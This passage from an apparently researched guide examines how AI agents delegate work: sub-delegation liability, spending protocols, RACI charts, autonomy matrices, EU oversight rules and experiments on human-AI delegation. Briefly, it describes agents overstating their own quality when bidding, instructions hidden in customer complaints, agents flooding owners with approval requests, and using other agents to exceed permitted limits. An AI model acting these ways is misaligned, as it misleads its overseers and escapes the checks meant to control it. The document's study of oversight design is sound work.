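Tomašev and colleagues borrow several ideas from research on organisations. Four of them make fairly specific predictions about sub-delegation.

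**The principal-agent problem** arises when the person doing a job has different aims from the person who assigned it, and knows more about how it is going. Each sub-delegation adds another party with its own aims and information. The price agent's owner might earn commission from a grinder manufacturer. Even without such a motive, an agent that earns a fee per price might collect the same price twice. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that research on groups of agents also finds duplicated work, contradictions and corrupted shared data. Better incentives would do little to stop two honest agents from overwriting the same spreadsheet.

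**Span of control** is the number of workers one manager can supervise. Limits on this number imply that a coordinating agent will become a bottleneck as it adds sub-agents, and that a tired human supervisor will miss errors. These limits conflict with contract-first decomposition, which makes each piece of work easier to check but produces more pieces. If the owner can properly check 20 results a day and the agent produces 60, the other 40 will go unchecked unless software checks them.

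An **authority gradient** is a large gap in status or ability that discourages people from speaking up. The term comes from aviation. A highly capable agent may give a weaker one vague instructions, such as "get the Czech prices" without saying whether to include tax. The weaker agent may not object, because language models tend to go along with requests.

The **zone of indifference** is the range of instructions that a worker follows without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues trace the idea to a 1938 book by the business executive Chester Barnard. An AI agent typically complies with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents unquestioned. That is how the customer came to be offered €11 for a new kettle handle. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous, though asking too often causes consent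 fatigue.

### Who answers for a sub-agent's mistake

The owner has an agreement with the research agent's supplier but none with the price agent's, so under the framework the research agent checks the price agent's work and signs a report on it. The owner's side checks the research agent's own work and whether it checked the price agent properly. Each side is responsible for the work it subcontracts, so if the prices are wrong and the shop loses money, the shop claims from the research agent's side, which can then claim from the price agent's side.

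This makes sense if the agents belong to different companies that can pay, but it doesn't help if the shop owns both, because it would be claiming from itself.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Software has no money of its own, so in practice its owner would have to accept the liability, preferably before the agent starts work.

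Finding the source of a mistake is difficult too. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes logs that show which agent called an outside service but not which agent had assigned the task. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a coordinating agent has authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, and that the sub-agents, which control the work, lack the wider context. According to *AI Identity* (2026), credentials that prove authority across more than one hand-over were still "pre-production".

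*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes a formula for dividing responsibility. Each hand-over has a degree between 0 and 1, and an agent's responsibility weight is the share of the decision it received minus the share it passed on. Suppose the owner hands over 0.8 of the decision to the research agent, which passes half of that to the price agent. The research agent's weight is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the price agent's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

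*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* includes a proof that the weights always add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8. The proof holds only if the owner delegates the entire decision, because the formula gives the owner no weight. This omission is unfortunate because the owner is the only one of the three who can be held accountable.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between agents, takes a more practical approach, in which an agent's record reflects its own work, how well it chose its sub-agents, and the terms on which it hired them. A supplier whose agent keeps hiring price agents that perform badly would then lose customers.

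### The complexity floor

Negotiating, writing a contract, monitoring and verifying all take time and computing. For a task that is short, predictable and not very important, this overhead would exceed the task's value. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe a "complexity floor", below which tasks should be delegated without the framework.

The paper gives no figure for the floor, but the shop can estimate one. Suppose its refund agent can hold an auction to choose a specialist that assesses photos. The auction costs 30 cents per claim and reduces wrong decisions from 10% to 8% of claims. If a wrong decision costs the price of the product, then before the cost of the auction, the shop saves an average of €1.20 per claim on a €60 kettle and 8 cents on a €4 phone case. The auction pays for itself only on products that cost more than €15. The shop could lower the floor by holding one auction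 a year instead of one per claim.

The floor also exposes the shop to fraud. A thousand false claims for phone cases would cost it €4,000 in total, but each would be too small for careful treatment. The shop should monitor the total even if it ignores the individual claims.

Using several agents may not help. Zhu and Cai cite an experiment in which a single agent matched or beat several multi-agent systems on multi-step reasoning, given the same computing budget. The experiment covered only some models and one type of problem, but it is a good reason to try one agent first.

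### Markets, registries and exaggerated bids

The DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues is conceptual and reports no trial, so Tomasev and Yadav go too far when they describe it as a study that proves how delegation involves intelligence.

A central registry could list agents with their skills, records and availability, but Tomašev and colleagues think it is unlikely to scale. They prefer decentralised market hubs, where delegators advertise tasks and agents bid. In one example, an agent offers to do a job for about $5 in five minutes and puts up a deposit of 50 cents. A trial would be particularly useful for testing this preference for markets.

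Bidders may exaggerate. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which overstated their quality:

| How the delegator chose | Average quality of the work (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Highest quality according to the agents themselves | 0.55 |
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 |

The result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Delegating by self-reported quality did worse than choosing at random in ten of 36 variations. Prakash also tried ten tasks with three versions of Claude. Delegating by self-reported quality led to an average score of 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for both random choice and verified quality. The test with real models therefore confirmed that exaggerated self-reports can mislead a delegator, but it did not show that using verified quality is better than choosing at random.

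Tomašev and colleagues would require certificates and records of past work in addition to bids. Somebody has to issue the certificates and keep them current, which looks much like running a registry. A shop that needs only one price agent can avoid that work by testing three and keeping the best.

Prakash also wrote software for delegation contracts, which set a budget, a deadline and a maximum number of further hand-overs. The software records the maximum but doesn't enforce it.

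### AESP: a protocol for agents that spend money

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) implements part of the framework as an open-source protocol that lets agents make payments within limits set by a human owner. Before signing a payment, a program checks the amount, time, recipient, payment network, method and remaining balance, whether the payment fits the budget, and whether it is the agent's first. A payment that passes goes through automatically. Otherwise, the owner has 30 minutes to decide whether to approve it. Raising a budget requires a fingerprint or face scan.

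AESP allows at most five levels of sub-delegation. A sub-agent can receive only rights that its parent has, and its spending also counts against its parent's budget. If the research agent has €50 and gives the price agent €20, the two together can't spend more than €50. Requests for review always go to the owner, so one agent can't approve another's unusual payment. However, a large group of agents can flood the owner with requests, and Wang acknowledges that AESP doesn't yet limit how many they send.

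Wang maps five of the nine DeepMind components to parts of AESP, with varying success:

| Component | What AESP provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A queue of payments to review, and an emergency freeze | Progress on the work itself |
| Trust and reputation | Identity certificates signed by the owner | A record of past performance |
| Permissions | The eight checks and three levels of approval | Limits on work that involves no payment |
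| Verified completion | Agreements signed by both agents | A test of whether the work is any good |
| Security | Signing keys that the agent cannot read | Protection if someone takes over the owner's phone |

The mapping omits decomposition, assignment, optimisation and coordination, although AESP lets agents negotiate prices. AESP is best described as an implementation of the framework's permissions and part of its security.

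Wang has run 208 software tests but has not yet reported how well AESP stops unauthorised payments. The planned experiment uses 1,000 invented attacks, and the target is to block at least 90% automatically. About 950 of them break a rule that the program checks, so the experiment will mostly show whether the code works. A real attacker would study the rules and stay within them. It is also unclear what counts as an automatic block, because the full protocol sends failed requests to the owner.

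### What existing protocols lack

Tomašev and colleagues compare their requirements with four protocols that agents already use:

| Protocol | What it does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects AI models to tools and data | Fine limits on use, reputation and liability |
| A2A | Lets agents find one another and exchange tasks | Proof that a "completed" task is complete |
| AP2 | Lets agents spend money under a signed mandate | Payment that waits for verified work |
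| UCP | Gives shopping agents and sellers a common language | Support for tasks other than purchases |

The suggested additions are modest. For example, an A2A task could list the evidence the delegator will require, such as a signed test log, and an agent that can't supply it would have to decline. Zhu and Cai examined newer versions of MCP and A2A, up to August 2026, and concluded that neither establishes whether another agent is trustworthy or whether its finished work is what the delegator wanted.

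### Keeping people able to judge the work

Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing a person in a chain only to take the blame. They would make approval deliberately harder when a case is uncertain or important, for example by requiring a written reason, and let routine cases through. They also worry that cheap agents will win business by skipping checks and that only rich customers will be able to afford safe delegation. They propose that tasks such as payments have a minimum level of verification that nobody could skip to save money.

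To preserve people's skills, the system would sometimes give them work that an agent could do faster. It could also choose tasks slightly beyond a junior employee's current ability and reduce the agent's help as the employee improves. A new buyer at the shop might compare grinder prices by hand, which is dull but teaches them to recognize a suspicious price. Under HAIF, the team schedules such practice, whereas here the software that assigns the work would include it. A shop might not leave that setting on during the Christmas rush.

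### When an AI agent hires a person

The research agent can't walk into a store and count grinders, but it can hire a person to do it through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. The site holds the payment until the job is done, and it now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles.

So far, people seem to do most of the hiring. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a researcher's count of 779 listings, of which 676 were labeled "human" and 72 were labeled as an agent or bot. One worker in Budapest earned $70 for holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but an artist had offered the money.

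However, the labels are not reliable. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 listings from February and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software, though almost all 303 were labelled "human". People can use those channels too, so the true share of agents is unknown, and workers can't tell who employs them. Some of the listings were for help with fraud or impersonation. Like an agent, a worker who sees only one small errand may not recognise what it is for.

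AI agents most often delegate to people by asking for a missing detail, an approval or a password. Zhu and Cai call this "an escalation pattern, not a settled protocol". They found no general protocol for recruiting people, paying them and checking their work.

Tomašev and colleagues note that software already assigns tasks to people and sets their targets in ride-hailing and logistics. Research links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. They want contracts to protect the worker as well as the delegator, with compensation for cancelled tasks. If the store's manager throws out the worker counting grinders before the count is finished, the worker should still get paid and should have the phone number of a person at the shop.

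## RACI charts that include an AI agent

Many organisations that delegate work to an AI agent already have RACI charts for the people involved, so the obvious way to include the agent is to add a column for it. Two published charts do this differently, although each makes a program accountable (A) for one task.

### A bank's chart for loan decisions

In *HADA*, Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025) describe a system that lets a bank's staff and customers question and correct the program that decides on short-term loans. Each role, such as data scientist or customer, has its own AI agent to talk to. They trained the loan program on public data about 614 past applications and ran scripted scenarios in a test environment, so no real loan depended on it.

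Their chart covers eight tasks. Here are six of them, with a column for each letter:

| Task | R (does the work) | A (answers for it) | C (consulted) | I (informed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the loan program to the bank's targets | Data scientist | Data scientist | Business manager | Credit chief, system |
| Approve a new version | Business manager | Business manager | Data scientist, system | Credit chief, audit manager, ethics manager |
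| Decide on one loan | System | Business manager | Customer | Nobody |
| Audit one loan decision | Audit manager | Audit manager | Data scientist, system | Credit chief, business manager, ethics manager, customer |
| Handle an ethical concern | Ethics manager | Ethics manager | Data scientist, system | Credit chief, business manager, audit manager |
| Create work tickets | System | System | Business manager, data scientist, audit manager, ethics manager | Credit chief, customer |

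In the third row, the system makes the decision and the business manager answers for it. The scenarios test this arrangement. The bank decides to focus on reducing losses instead of winning new customers, and the data scientist finds that the system predicts losses better if it uses the applicant's postcode. Postcodes reflect local incomes, so the system may now penalise people for living in a poor area. Nobody at the bank notices until a customer complains. An audit traces the decision, and the ethics manager removes the postcode.

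The chart shows that the data scientist answers for the change to the program, and the business manager for both the release and the loan. It also shows why the bank missed the problem. The ethics manager is only informed (I) about new versions, and so hears about the postcode after the release. Changing that I to a C (consulted) would move the ethics check to before the release.

Other gaps are harder to see because letters or rows are missing. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta list logging among the system's duties, but the chart has no row for it, so nobody is accountable for a missing log. The applicant has no I on the loan decision, and a customer who raises an ethical concern has no letter on that task. A separate table of roles gives the credit chief final sign-off on new versions, but that person has an I in the chart.

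The chart also makes the system accountable (A) for creating tickets, which are the work assignments it sends to staff. The complaint about postcodes is one of these tickets. If the system sends it to someone who left the bank in March, the chart makes the system accountable for the mistake. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta offer the chart as one possible arrangement, and a bank that copies it should make a person accountable for creating tickets instead.

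### Two signatures and three people at the off switch

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes AAM/5C, a design for large companies in which agents find and repair faults in the company's computer systems. Goujon, an engineer at IBM, has not yet tested the design. Its chart has 14 tasks and ten columns, and only one column belongs to an agent. Most rows cover the work of governing agents, such as writing their rules. Three rows are unusual:

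| Task | R | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a new rule for agents into production | Policy engineer | Intent architect and policy auditor | Business owner, security chief, data protection officer |
| Trigger the emergency stop | Intent architect, policy auditor and security chief | Intent architect | Business owner |
| Detect agents that are stuck waiting for each other | Mediator (an agent) | Mediator | Policy engineer, policy auditor, skills engineer |

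The intent architect sets the agents' goals and limits, the policy engineer writes the detailed rules, and the policy auditor checks them.

The first row breaks the RACI rule of one A per task because Goujon uses two As to mean that two people must sign. The rules determine what every agent may do, so Goujon doesn't want one careless person, or one thief with a stolen password, to be able to loosen them. Tightening a rule takes only one person. This is a good safeguard, but the A here means "approves", as it did in the Michigan prisons department. Approving is different from answering for the result. If a new rule lets the shop's agent refund €1,000 instead of €100, each signatory can say they relied on the other. A shop could keep both signatures, give one signatory the A, and record the second signature as a gate.

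In the second row, three people hold an R for the emergency stop. This could mean that any of them may stop the agents alone or that all three must act together. The difference matters a great deal if an agent is paying false claims at 2 am. The business owner's C adds to the problem, because C means consultation before a decision, and someone following the chart literally would phone the business owner first. The letters can't express "any one of you may stop the agents without asking, then tell the others", so the shop should write that sentence next to the off switch.

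The third row gives the A to an agent, the mediator. For example, the refund agent might wait for the stock agent to accept a returned kettle while the stock agent waits for the refund. If the mediator fails to detect this deadlock, it is accountable for its own failure. Goujon has the intent architect supervise the mediator, which makes that person the obvious choice for the A, but this row gives them only an I.

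### Which letters an AI agent can hold

McDaniel (2026), of the research firm Gartner, advises supply-chain managers that software can fill every role in a RACI chart except accountable. An agent can be responsible for doing the work, and a team can consult a model of a senior architect's knowledge instead of waiting 48 hours for a meeting. McDaniel's example of the informed role is a bot that sends people updates. Strictly speaking, that bot is responsible for informing, and the people who receive the updates hold the informed role. But an agent can sensibly hold that role too, since when the manager changes the refund policy, the agent needs the new version as much as the clerks do.

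A more cautious approach is to give an agent only a C (consulted). COMET's sample chart did this for aircraft inspections, where the inspector does the work and may ask the AI for advice. It would suit the kettle example if the agent only recommends a refund and the clerk decides and pays. If the agent sends the money, however, a C is misleading, because either nobody has the R (responsible) for paying or it belongs to a clerk who never saw the payments.

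The strictest position is that an agent is a tool and gets no letter, just as a card terminal would get none. Calderonio's distinction between activation and delegation supports this position. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) has a chart for small and medium-sized companies that omits the agent. Each of its eight rows has an accountable role and some consulted ones, but the rows all cover tasks in managing the agent, such as permissions, training and incident response. The chart therefore doesn't settle which letter the agent should hold for its own work. In the paper's invoice-checking example, the agent compares the invoice with the order and prepares the booking, while finance employees remain accountable for the payment. A row for comparing invoices would need an R, and the agent does that work.

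(One of their accountable roles is simply "Management", which in most companies means several people who each assume it is somebody else.)

An agent's RACI letter should depend on what the agent does. An agent that a clerk uses to search for an order needs no letter. One that recommends a decision gets a C (consulted), and one that carries out an action gets an R (responsible), even if a person approves the action first. Recording the R shows managers which work people no longer do.

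Making an AI agent responsible (R) for a task makes one older version of RACI, used in Michigan, unusable. In that version, the person with the R answered for failures to act, such as leaving a complaint unread for a month. If an agent held the R, nobody would answer for that complaint, so the person who is accountable (A) has to answer for the agent's inaction as well as its mistakes.

### Why the A should belong to a person

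In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software agents that can explain themselves, demand explanations from others and learn from the process. They don't argue that only people can be accountable, but their survey of accountability research provides a useful test of how far an agent could be. In most of the definitions they survey, as in Bovens's, someone gives a report, answers questions and then faces a judgement.

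An example with robots in an earthquake zone illustrates this. A delivery robot arrives hours late, and the human operator asks why. The robot explains that it made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new map because its rules allowed this only if the old one was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour.

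If its explanations are reliable, a refund agent might be able to give the report and answer the questions. The judgement is harder, because it may call for a remedy. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds: correcting the error, punishing whoever was responsible, compensating the victim, and preventing a repetition. The agent could correct an error by sending the missing €60. Punishment means little to it, as Kacianka and Pretschner observed. It has no money of its own for compensation, though it could pay through insurance that somebody else bought. To prevent a repetition, it would have to change its own rules, which a prudent shop wouldn't allow.

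The rest of the earthquake story gives another reason to make a human accountable (the A in RACI). The operator also postpones the drones' maintenance to get fresher maps, and several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician. Because a person decided to postpone the maintenance, no robot could have answered for that decision.

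McDaniel argues more practically that an AI can't explain a compliance lapse to a board of directors, and that if its error leads to a lawsuit, the company fires the person who signed off. McDaniel says the accountable party must remain human "for now", so this advice applies to present institutions and doesn't rule out an accountable AI in the future.

McDaniel's example is a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that an AI coding agent called Kiro had caused it. AWS disputed this and blamed the people who had allowed Kiro's code into production. In McDaniel's view, Kiro did the work and those people were accountable. That may be right, but AWS sells Kiro, so it had good reason to prefer blaming people.

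### The EU's duty to assign human oversight

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This supports keeping people in charge but doesn't require a single accountable person. A bank could assign oversight of its loan program to five trained employees and make their manager accountable (the A in RACI).

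The duty does not take effect until December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use (Annex III of the Act), and August 2, 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws (Annex I), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Guides written before the postponement give August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the dates and also limits how the Act affects older systems. For example, if a private bank's loan program is already in use on the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

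A loan program like the one in HADA would probably be high-risk, while a kettle refund agent probably wouldn't. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a company needs a written reason for such a classification. It also reports that teams asked for evidence of human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A RACI chart would have the same weakness, because it can show that the support manager is accountable, but not that the manager has had any training or can stop the agent.

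Article 26 is still useful for finding rows missing from a RACI chart. It requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents certain risks, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. For Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people, deployers must also tell those people that they are subject to the system. The HADA chart has no row for keeping logs or for telling applicants about the AI.

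### Two very different agents with the same chart

Suppose the shop has two refund agents, one for kitchen goods and one for garden tools. Each pays 200 refunds a week, four of them wrong. The support manager approves every kitchen refund before the money leaves, but only looks at a random 10% of the garden refunds afterwards:

| | Kitchen agent | Garden agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work (R) | Agent | Agent |
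| Answers for it (A) | Support manager | Support manager |
| Refunds checked before payment | 200 | 0 |
| Refunds checked after payment | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong refunds that nobody looks at | 0 | 3.6 on average |

Only the first two lines would appear in a RACI chart, and they are identical. A manager who inherits the chart can't tell from it that one job takes ten hours a week and the other takes one hour, at three minutes per refund.

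Separate rows for proposing, approving and paying a refund would help a little, because the kitchen agent's chart would then show that someone approves refunds. It still wouldn't show the €100 limit. Nor would it show whether approval comes before payment, because the rows of a RACI chart have no fixed order.

A RACI chart has no expiry date, so the refund agent stays marked R (responsible) even after the supplier replaces the model. If the agent starts sending photos to a specialist photo agent, the chart also stays the same unless someone remembers to add a column. Either change should prompt the shop to reconsider the arrangement.

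### The Security Autonomy Matrix

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) provides a table that records most of what a RACI chart omits. Zeltser wrote it for cybersecurity teams, whose agents delete suspicious emails or disconnect infected computers, but says it also works for agents that pay invoices or screen job applicants. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security tasks as informal, with no policy. Such a team can find out what an agent may do only by looking through its settings and asking whoever set it up.

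The matrix has a row for each workflow in which a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. It uses five autonomy levels. The last column below is an addition that connects them to RACI:

| Level | What happens | The agent's letter |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person does everything | None |
| L1, advisory | The AI recommends or drafts, and a person acts | C |
| L2, supervised | The AI acts after a person approves | R |
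| L3, conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions | R |
| L4, independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits it afterwards | R |

In a summary for SANS, Zeltser calls the move from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority, because L3 is the first level at which the AI acts without a person's approval. A RACI chart gives the AI an R at both levels, which is the problem with the two refund agents.

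Each kind of action gets its own level. The five kinds are read, write, send (contact anyone outside the team), spend and delete. An action is a write if the AI can undo every change itself, in the same system and with the authority it already has; otherwise it is a delete. Disconnecting a computer from the network is a write, because the AI can reconnect it. Moving a suspicious file into quarantine is a delete, because restoring it requires a saved copy, which may have expired by the time someone needs it.

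One of Zeltser's sample rows is for cleaning up old firewall rules, which control what traffic may enter a network. The AI may turn off a rule without approval if nothing has used it for 90 days, but an engineer has to approve each permanent deletion. After two quarters without an incident, the AI could be allowed to delete rules without approval, within limits. One outage would be a reason to require a person's approval for turning off rules as well.

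A row for the kitchen agent might look like this, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Refunds for damaged goods; starts when a customer complains |
| Autonomy | Read L4 (this customer's order, emails and photos only); write L3 (updates the status of the complaint); send L2; spend L2 up to €100 and L1 above; delete L0 |
| Accountable person | The support manager |
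| Gate | A clerk opens the photo and approves each payment and reply |
| Residual risk and safeguard | A clerk approves a false claim in a hurry. The agent can spend at most €1,000 a day, and a second clerk judges 40 of its proposals a month |
| Reevaluation | Two wrong proposals in a month: reduce spend to L1. A quarter without errors: consider L3 up to €20. Reopen if the model changes. Expires March 1 |

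The garden agent's row would show the difference, with "spend L3" and a gate after payment. A clerk approves the kitchen refunds so that the manager doesn't have to look at 200 photos a week. The second clerk judges the agent's proposals, including those the first clerk rejected, so that the shop can learn how the agent would do alone. Even after a quarter with 120 correct proposals and no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, which is a good reason to start with a €20 limit.

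Strangers write the complaints and can hide instructions in them. For agents that read such text, Zeltser recommends L2 or lower for every action that would be costly or hard to reverse, or tighter limits on what the agent can access. If one action falls into two classes, such as a command that both pays and notifies the customer, the lower level applies.

When a row expires, everything above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it. Zeltser wants this to be annoying, so that people renew on time. But in the kitchen agent's row, a clerk would have to approve every harmless search for an order, while the risky payments, already at L2, would continue as before. Clerks with hundreds of searches to approve might also start approving them without looking. On expiry, the shop could instead lower the agent's right to spend to L1 and leave the searches as they are.

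The matrix has no column for sub-delegation, but Zeltser gives the rule that an agent may not use another agent to do anything it couldn't do itself. If the refund agent can't pay €500, it may not ask the finance agent to pay it either. Zeltser adds that giving each agent its own identity doesn't enforce this rule, so the software has to check for it separately. The shop could note in the gate column which agents the refund agent may call.

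Zeltser's sample values are invented, and the guide includes no trial of its approach. Zeltser supports the approach by citing older practices, such as setting expiry dates for exceptions to security policy and gradually giving medical residents more independence.

### When the accountable person can only take the blame

Naming the accountable person in the chart is much easier than giving that person any control. Koch and Wellbrock warn against using employees as "liability buffers for poorly designed systems", people who are formally responsible but powerless in practice. McDaniel expects the burden on accountable people to grow because they have to manage far more output than before.

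Checking a complaint against a photo takes perhaps three minutes, so checking 200 refunds a week takes ten hours. If the shop gives the clerk only two hours, each refund gets 36 seconds. The clerk will approve nearly everything, and after a bad refund the log will show that a human approved it.

Koch and Wellbrock recommend giving reviewers time, clear criteria, access to the evidence, training, and the authority to reject or correct the result. They also recommend that the company train employees before expecting them to be more productive, and that it measure the hidden time people spend correcting the agent. Otherwise the company may count hours as saved when employees spent them on unrecorded corrections. These recommendations are right, but the expense of following them removes much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

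A cheaper option is to let the agent do less. Under Zeltser's rule, an organisation that cannot enforce a level of autonomy through software or manual checks should lower it to one it can enforce. In two hours a week, the shop can properly check 40 refunds, but approving all 200 would leave only 36 seconds for each. It could have the agent prepare only the 40 simplest, or let it pay very small claims alone under a strict daily limit and use the two hours to check the rest.

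It also helps to define what the accountable person answers for. No business manager can check every loan, but the manager in HADA's chart approves new versions of the program and so has power over how it works. Cranefield and Oren point out that people are usually held to an acceptable standard, not a perfect one. A passenger can't reasonably complain about a 25-minute taxi ride if the driver estimated 20 to 30 minutes, and a city that built its drains for a once-in-20-years storm may have a good defence after a once-in-100-years flood. The shop could similarly agree that up to 2% of refunds may be wrong. The support manager would then answer for keeping errors within that limit, running the checks and stopping the agent when something looks odd, but would not face discipline over a single wrong refund.

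This protects the manager only if someone more senior has agreed to the 2% and to the hours for checking. If the finance manager later cuts those hours, the finance manager should answer for the consequences. A customer whose refund was wrongly refused should still get the €60, even if the error rate that month was low.

### Using a delegation framework and a RACI chart together

It is best to begin with the delegation framework, because the agent's letter in the chart depends on its autonomy level:

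1. **List the tasks.** Include the work that the agent creates, such as checking samples, keeping logs and switching it off.
2. **Choose the autonomy.** Rate each task with a framework, for example with HAIF's four ratings, and set a level for each kind of action.
3. **Assign the letters.** Give the agent no letter, a C or an R according to its level, and give one person the A.
4. **Test each A.** Ask whether that person can see the agent's record, can lower its limits today, and has hours set aside for the job. If not, change the person, the hours or the level.
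5. **Write the matrix row.** Refer to it from the chart, so that a reader can go from the letter to the limits.
6. **Set the permissions.** Make the payment system enforce the row, and compare the two at each review.

At the third step the shop will find that Zeltser names one accountable person for each workflow, while RACI has one for each task. In the shop's original chart, the support manager answered for refund decisions and the finance manager for payments. The shop could keep two matrix rows, but it is simpler to have the support manager answer for everything the agent does and the finance manager answer for checking it:

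| Task | Refund agent | Clerks | Support manager | Finance manager | Entry in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order and propose a refund | R | | A | | Read L4, write L3 |
| Approve refunds up to €100 | C | R | A | | Gate |
| Pay approved refunds up to €100 | R | I | A | I | Spend L2 |
| Decide and pay refunds above €100 | C | R | A | C | Spend L1 |
| Judge 40 of the agent's proposals a month | | R | I | A | Safeguard |
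| Renew or change the agent's limits | I | C | A, R | C | Expires March 1 |
| Stop the agent | | R | A, R | R | Anyone with an R may act alone |

The fifth row makes the finance manager accountable (A) so that the support manager doesn't evaluate their own work. Goujon similarly bars the person who writes a policy from auditing it.

If the agent is later trusted to pay small refunds alone, the shop has to change the matrix, the payment system and probably the chart on the same day. The easiest mistake is to change only the payment system, because the refunds go out and nobody complains. The shop should also rehearse a failure. The manager could tell a clerk that the agent has just paid 30 false claims and ask what happens next. If the clerk has to look for the chart before stopping the agent, the shop should post the instructions for stopping it on the wall.

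## What experiments, user studies and a deleted database show

A shop that combines a delegation framework with a RACI chart assumes that its staff know which work to give the agent, that a clerk who reviews the agent's proposals will catch the bad ones, and that the support manager will take more care because the chart names that role. Researchers have tested the first two assumptions, though rarely with real agents in real jobs. They have studied the third much less.

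### Choosing which cases to hand over

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested whether people know when to pass a case to AI. In August 2018, 449 online workers labelled 100 photos of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each photo and earning five cents per correct answer. Some worked alone. Others could pass any photo to an image classifier, whose overall accuracy they knew but whose answers they couldn't see. For a third group, the classifier kept the photos it was confident about and a person's answer counted for the rest.

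| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could delegate to people | 87.0% |

The option to delegate helped people so little that the difference could be chance, and they would have done better to give the AI every photo. When the AI chose, almost any partner was useful: only three of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone. (The researchers worked out these pairs' scores afterwards from people's answers to all 100 photos, so nobody actually took orders from the classifier.)

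Dislike of AI doesn't seem to be the reason. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each photo from 1 to 4, and some were given a rule to delegate every photo they rated below 4. Those given the rule delegated 34% of the photos, compared with 13% for those without it, but were only slightly more accurate (76.7% versus 74.8%). When the software applied the rule automatically, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

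Fügener and colleagues blame a lack of metaknowledge, the ability to know what one knows. People's certainty matched the actual difficulty fairly well on easy photos but hardly at all on photos that fewer than 70% of people got right, and their choice of which of these harder photos to delegate was close to random. They still had some sense of what they knew, since they were right 87% of the time when most certain and 43% when least certain. Photos that confuse people may also tend to confuse the AI, in which case delegating them gains less than one would expect from the 77%. In a later experiment, showing people the correct answer after every photo made no difference.

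These experiments took place between 2018 and 2021 with a classifier that is primitive by current standards, and labelling photos is much simpler than handling complaints. They also looked at decisions about single cases, whereas in COMET and HAIF a team rates a whole type of task in advance, ideally from test results, which avoids some of the problem. The warning applies more to the lowest autonomy levels, where a clerk handles each complaint and decides by intuition when to use the agent.

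The classifier delegated well because it could estimate its own accuracy. Its average confidence was 76.9%, and it got 77 of the 100 photos right. When a language model writes "I am 95% sure", that estimate may be much less reliable. Before letting the refund agent choose which photos a clerk sees, the shop could run it on 500 old claims and check whether about 90% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right.

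Adding a person can even make decisions worse. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. People with AI typically did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. It showed losses on tasks that involved making a decision and gains on those that involved creating something.

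If the shop's agent judges cracks better than its clerks do, giving a clerk a veto might make refund decisions less accurate. The clerk could still be worth keeping for the rare claim that would cost thousands, because such claims hardly affect average accuracy.

### A delegation rule for clinical coding

Kumar and Chakraborty (*Prescribing Partnership*, 2026) tested a rule for when specialists should hand over high-stakes work to AI. Their Dynamic Delegation Boundary Framework is based on how critical the task is and how uncertain the AI is because of gaps in its knowledge. They used a customised language model to apply it to clinical coding, the translation of notes about a patient's care into standard codes.

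The F1 score was 0.82 with the framework and 0.74 without it. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that were assigned. If a system assigns exactly as many codes as the records need, 18 in 100 are wrong at a score of 0.82 and 26 in 100 at 0.74. Effort fell by 45% and mental burden by 37%. The best threshold for delegating was 0.75, and a method that learns by trial and reward lowered it to about 0.72.

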